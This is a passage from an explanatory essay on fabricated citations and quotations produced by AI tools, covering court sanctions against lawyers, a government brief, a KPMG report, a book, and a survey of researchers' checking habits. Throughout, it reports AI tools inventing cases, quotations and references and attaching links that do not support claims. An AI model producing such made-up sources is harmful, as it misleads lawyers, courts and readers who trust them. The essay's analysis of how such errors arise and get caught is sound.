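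Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. If that is right, the errors occurred despite the use of a tool with search. The lawyer had left the citation check to a junior colleague and a paralegal, and didn't read the authorities before signing. In November 2026, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but spared the firm, whose policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

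Another court had dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill reports that someone had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, and that the judge called this a coverup.

### A government brief, a consulting report and a book

Outsiders often find errors that an organization's own review missed. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over medication covered by the military's health program, the plaintiff discovered that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented several rulings. The court checked and agreed. The plaintiff had reason to read the citations closely, since each false one weakened the government's case.

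Unlike a court filing, a company's report has no opposing party to check its citations. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations* (Hale, June 2026) describes errors in a publication by the consulting firm KPMG. The article includes a warning from GPTZero about a rise in false citations, so an outside detection company apparently found the errors after the report was public. GPTZero sells software for finding such errors and benefits from the publicity. Its tool also wrongly flagged nearly half of the valid references in the CiteAudit test, so a count of its flags means little until someone has checked them by hand.

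Careful editing doesn't necessarily catch false quotations. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book about truth that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum later learned that 26 of its quotations were faulty. Editors improving the prose have little reason to look up a quotation that reads well. A separate pass to compare each quotation with its source would probably have caught most of the 26, with far less effort than the tracked changes took.

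### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers as part of their GhostCite study to estimate how common these habits are, which individual cases can't show. They kept 94 of the 97 responses they received.

- **Copying:** 39 of the 94 (41.5%) copy formatted reference entries without checking them.
- **Citing unread papers:** 13 of 75 AI users (17.3%) cite papers that an AI tool suggested without reading them.
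- **Reviewing:** 23 of 30 reviewers (76.7%) don't check references thoroughly, and 24 (80%) have never suspected a fabricated one.
- **Responding:** 44.4% would either check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, and so would not report it.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks because nearly three quarters of respondents get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which normally leads to a real work. Copying such an entry unchecked is therefore more likely to spread an error in the bibliographic record than a fabricated reference. Fabricated references can spread more directly through the 17.3% who cite papers suggested by AI without reading them, although some of these respondents may confirm that the paper exists.

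The reviewer figures come from only 30 people. Even if they had been a random sample of reviewers, the true share who don't check references thoroughly could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. People who answer a survey about false citations may also care about the subject more than most.

Self-reports are a weak measure of behavior. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 86.7% of respondents said they verify citations, but 41.5% said they copy entries without checking them. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the researchers suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence.

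In their discussion, Xu and colleagues also state that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates than those who didn't. The survey results include no such comparison, and a questionnaire about habits couldn't establish the claim, which would require examining the participants' own papers.

Of the 94 respondents, 86 held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, and three chose reviewers. Support for automatic reference checks in submission systems was also strong among 70.2% of respondents. Most apparently want authors to remain responsible but don't trust authors and reviewers to catch every error without help.

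### Why a citation looks convincing

Mixon blames the failure in *Noland* on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output because it looks systematic, and confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports one's case. An invented citation appeals to both because it is formatted like a real one and the lawyer receives it when a weak argument needs support.

The cases are consistent with this explanation but can't test it. They don't include lawyers who opened their citations and removed the false ones before filing, so court records can't show how often people check. Measuring the effect of citations on trust requires an experiment in which readers see the same answer with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none, while software records which links they open.

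In the donated chats that Amani and colleagues studied, a reader who assumed that the link next to a claim supported it would have been wrong more than half the time.
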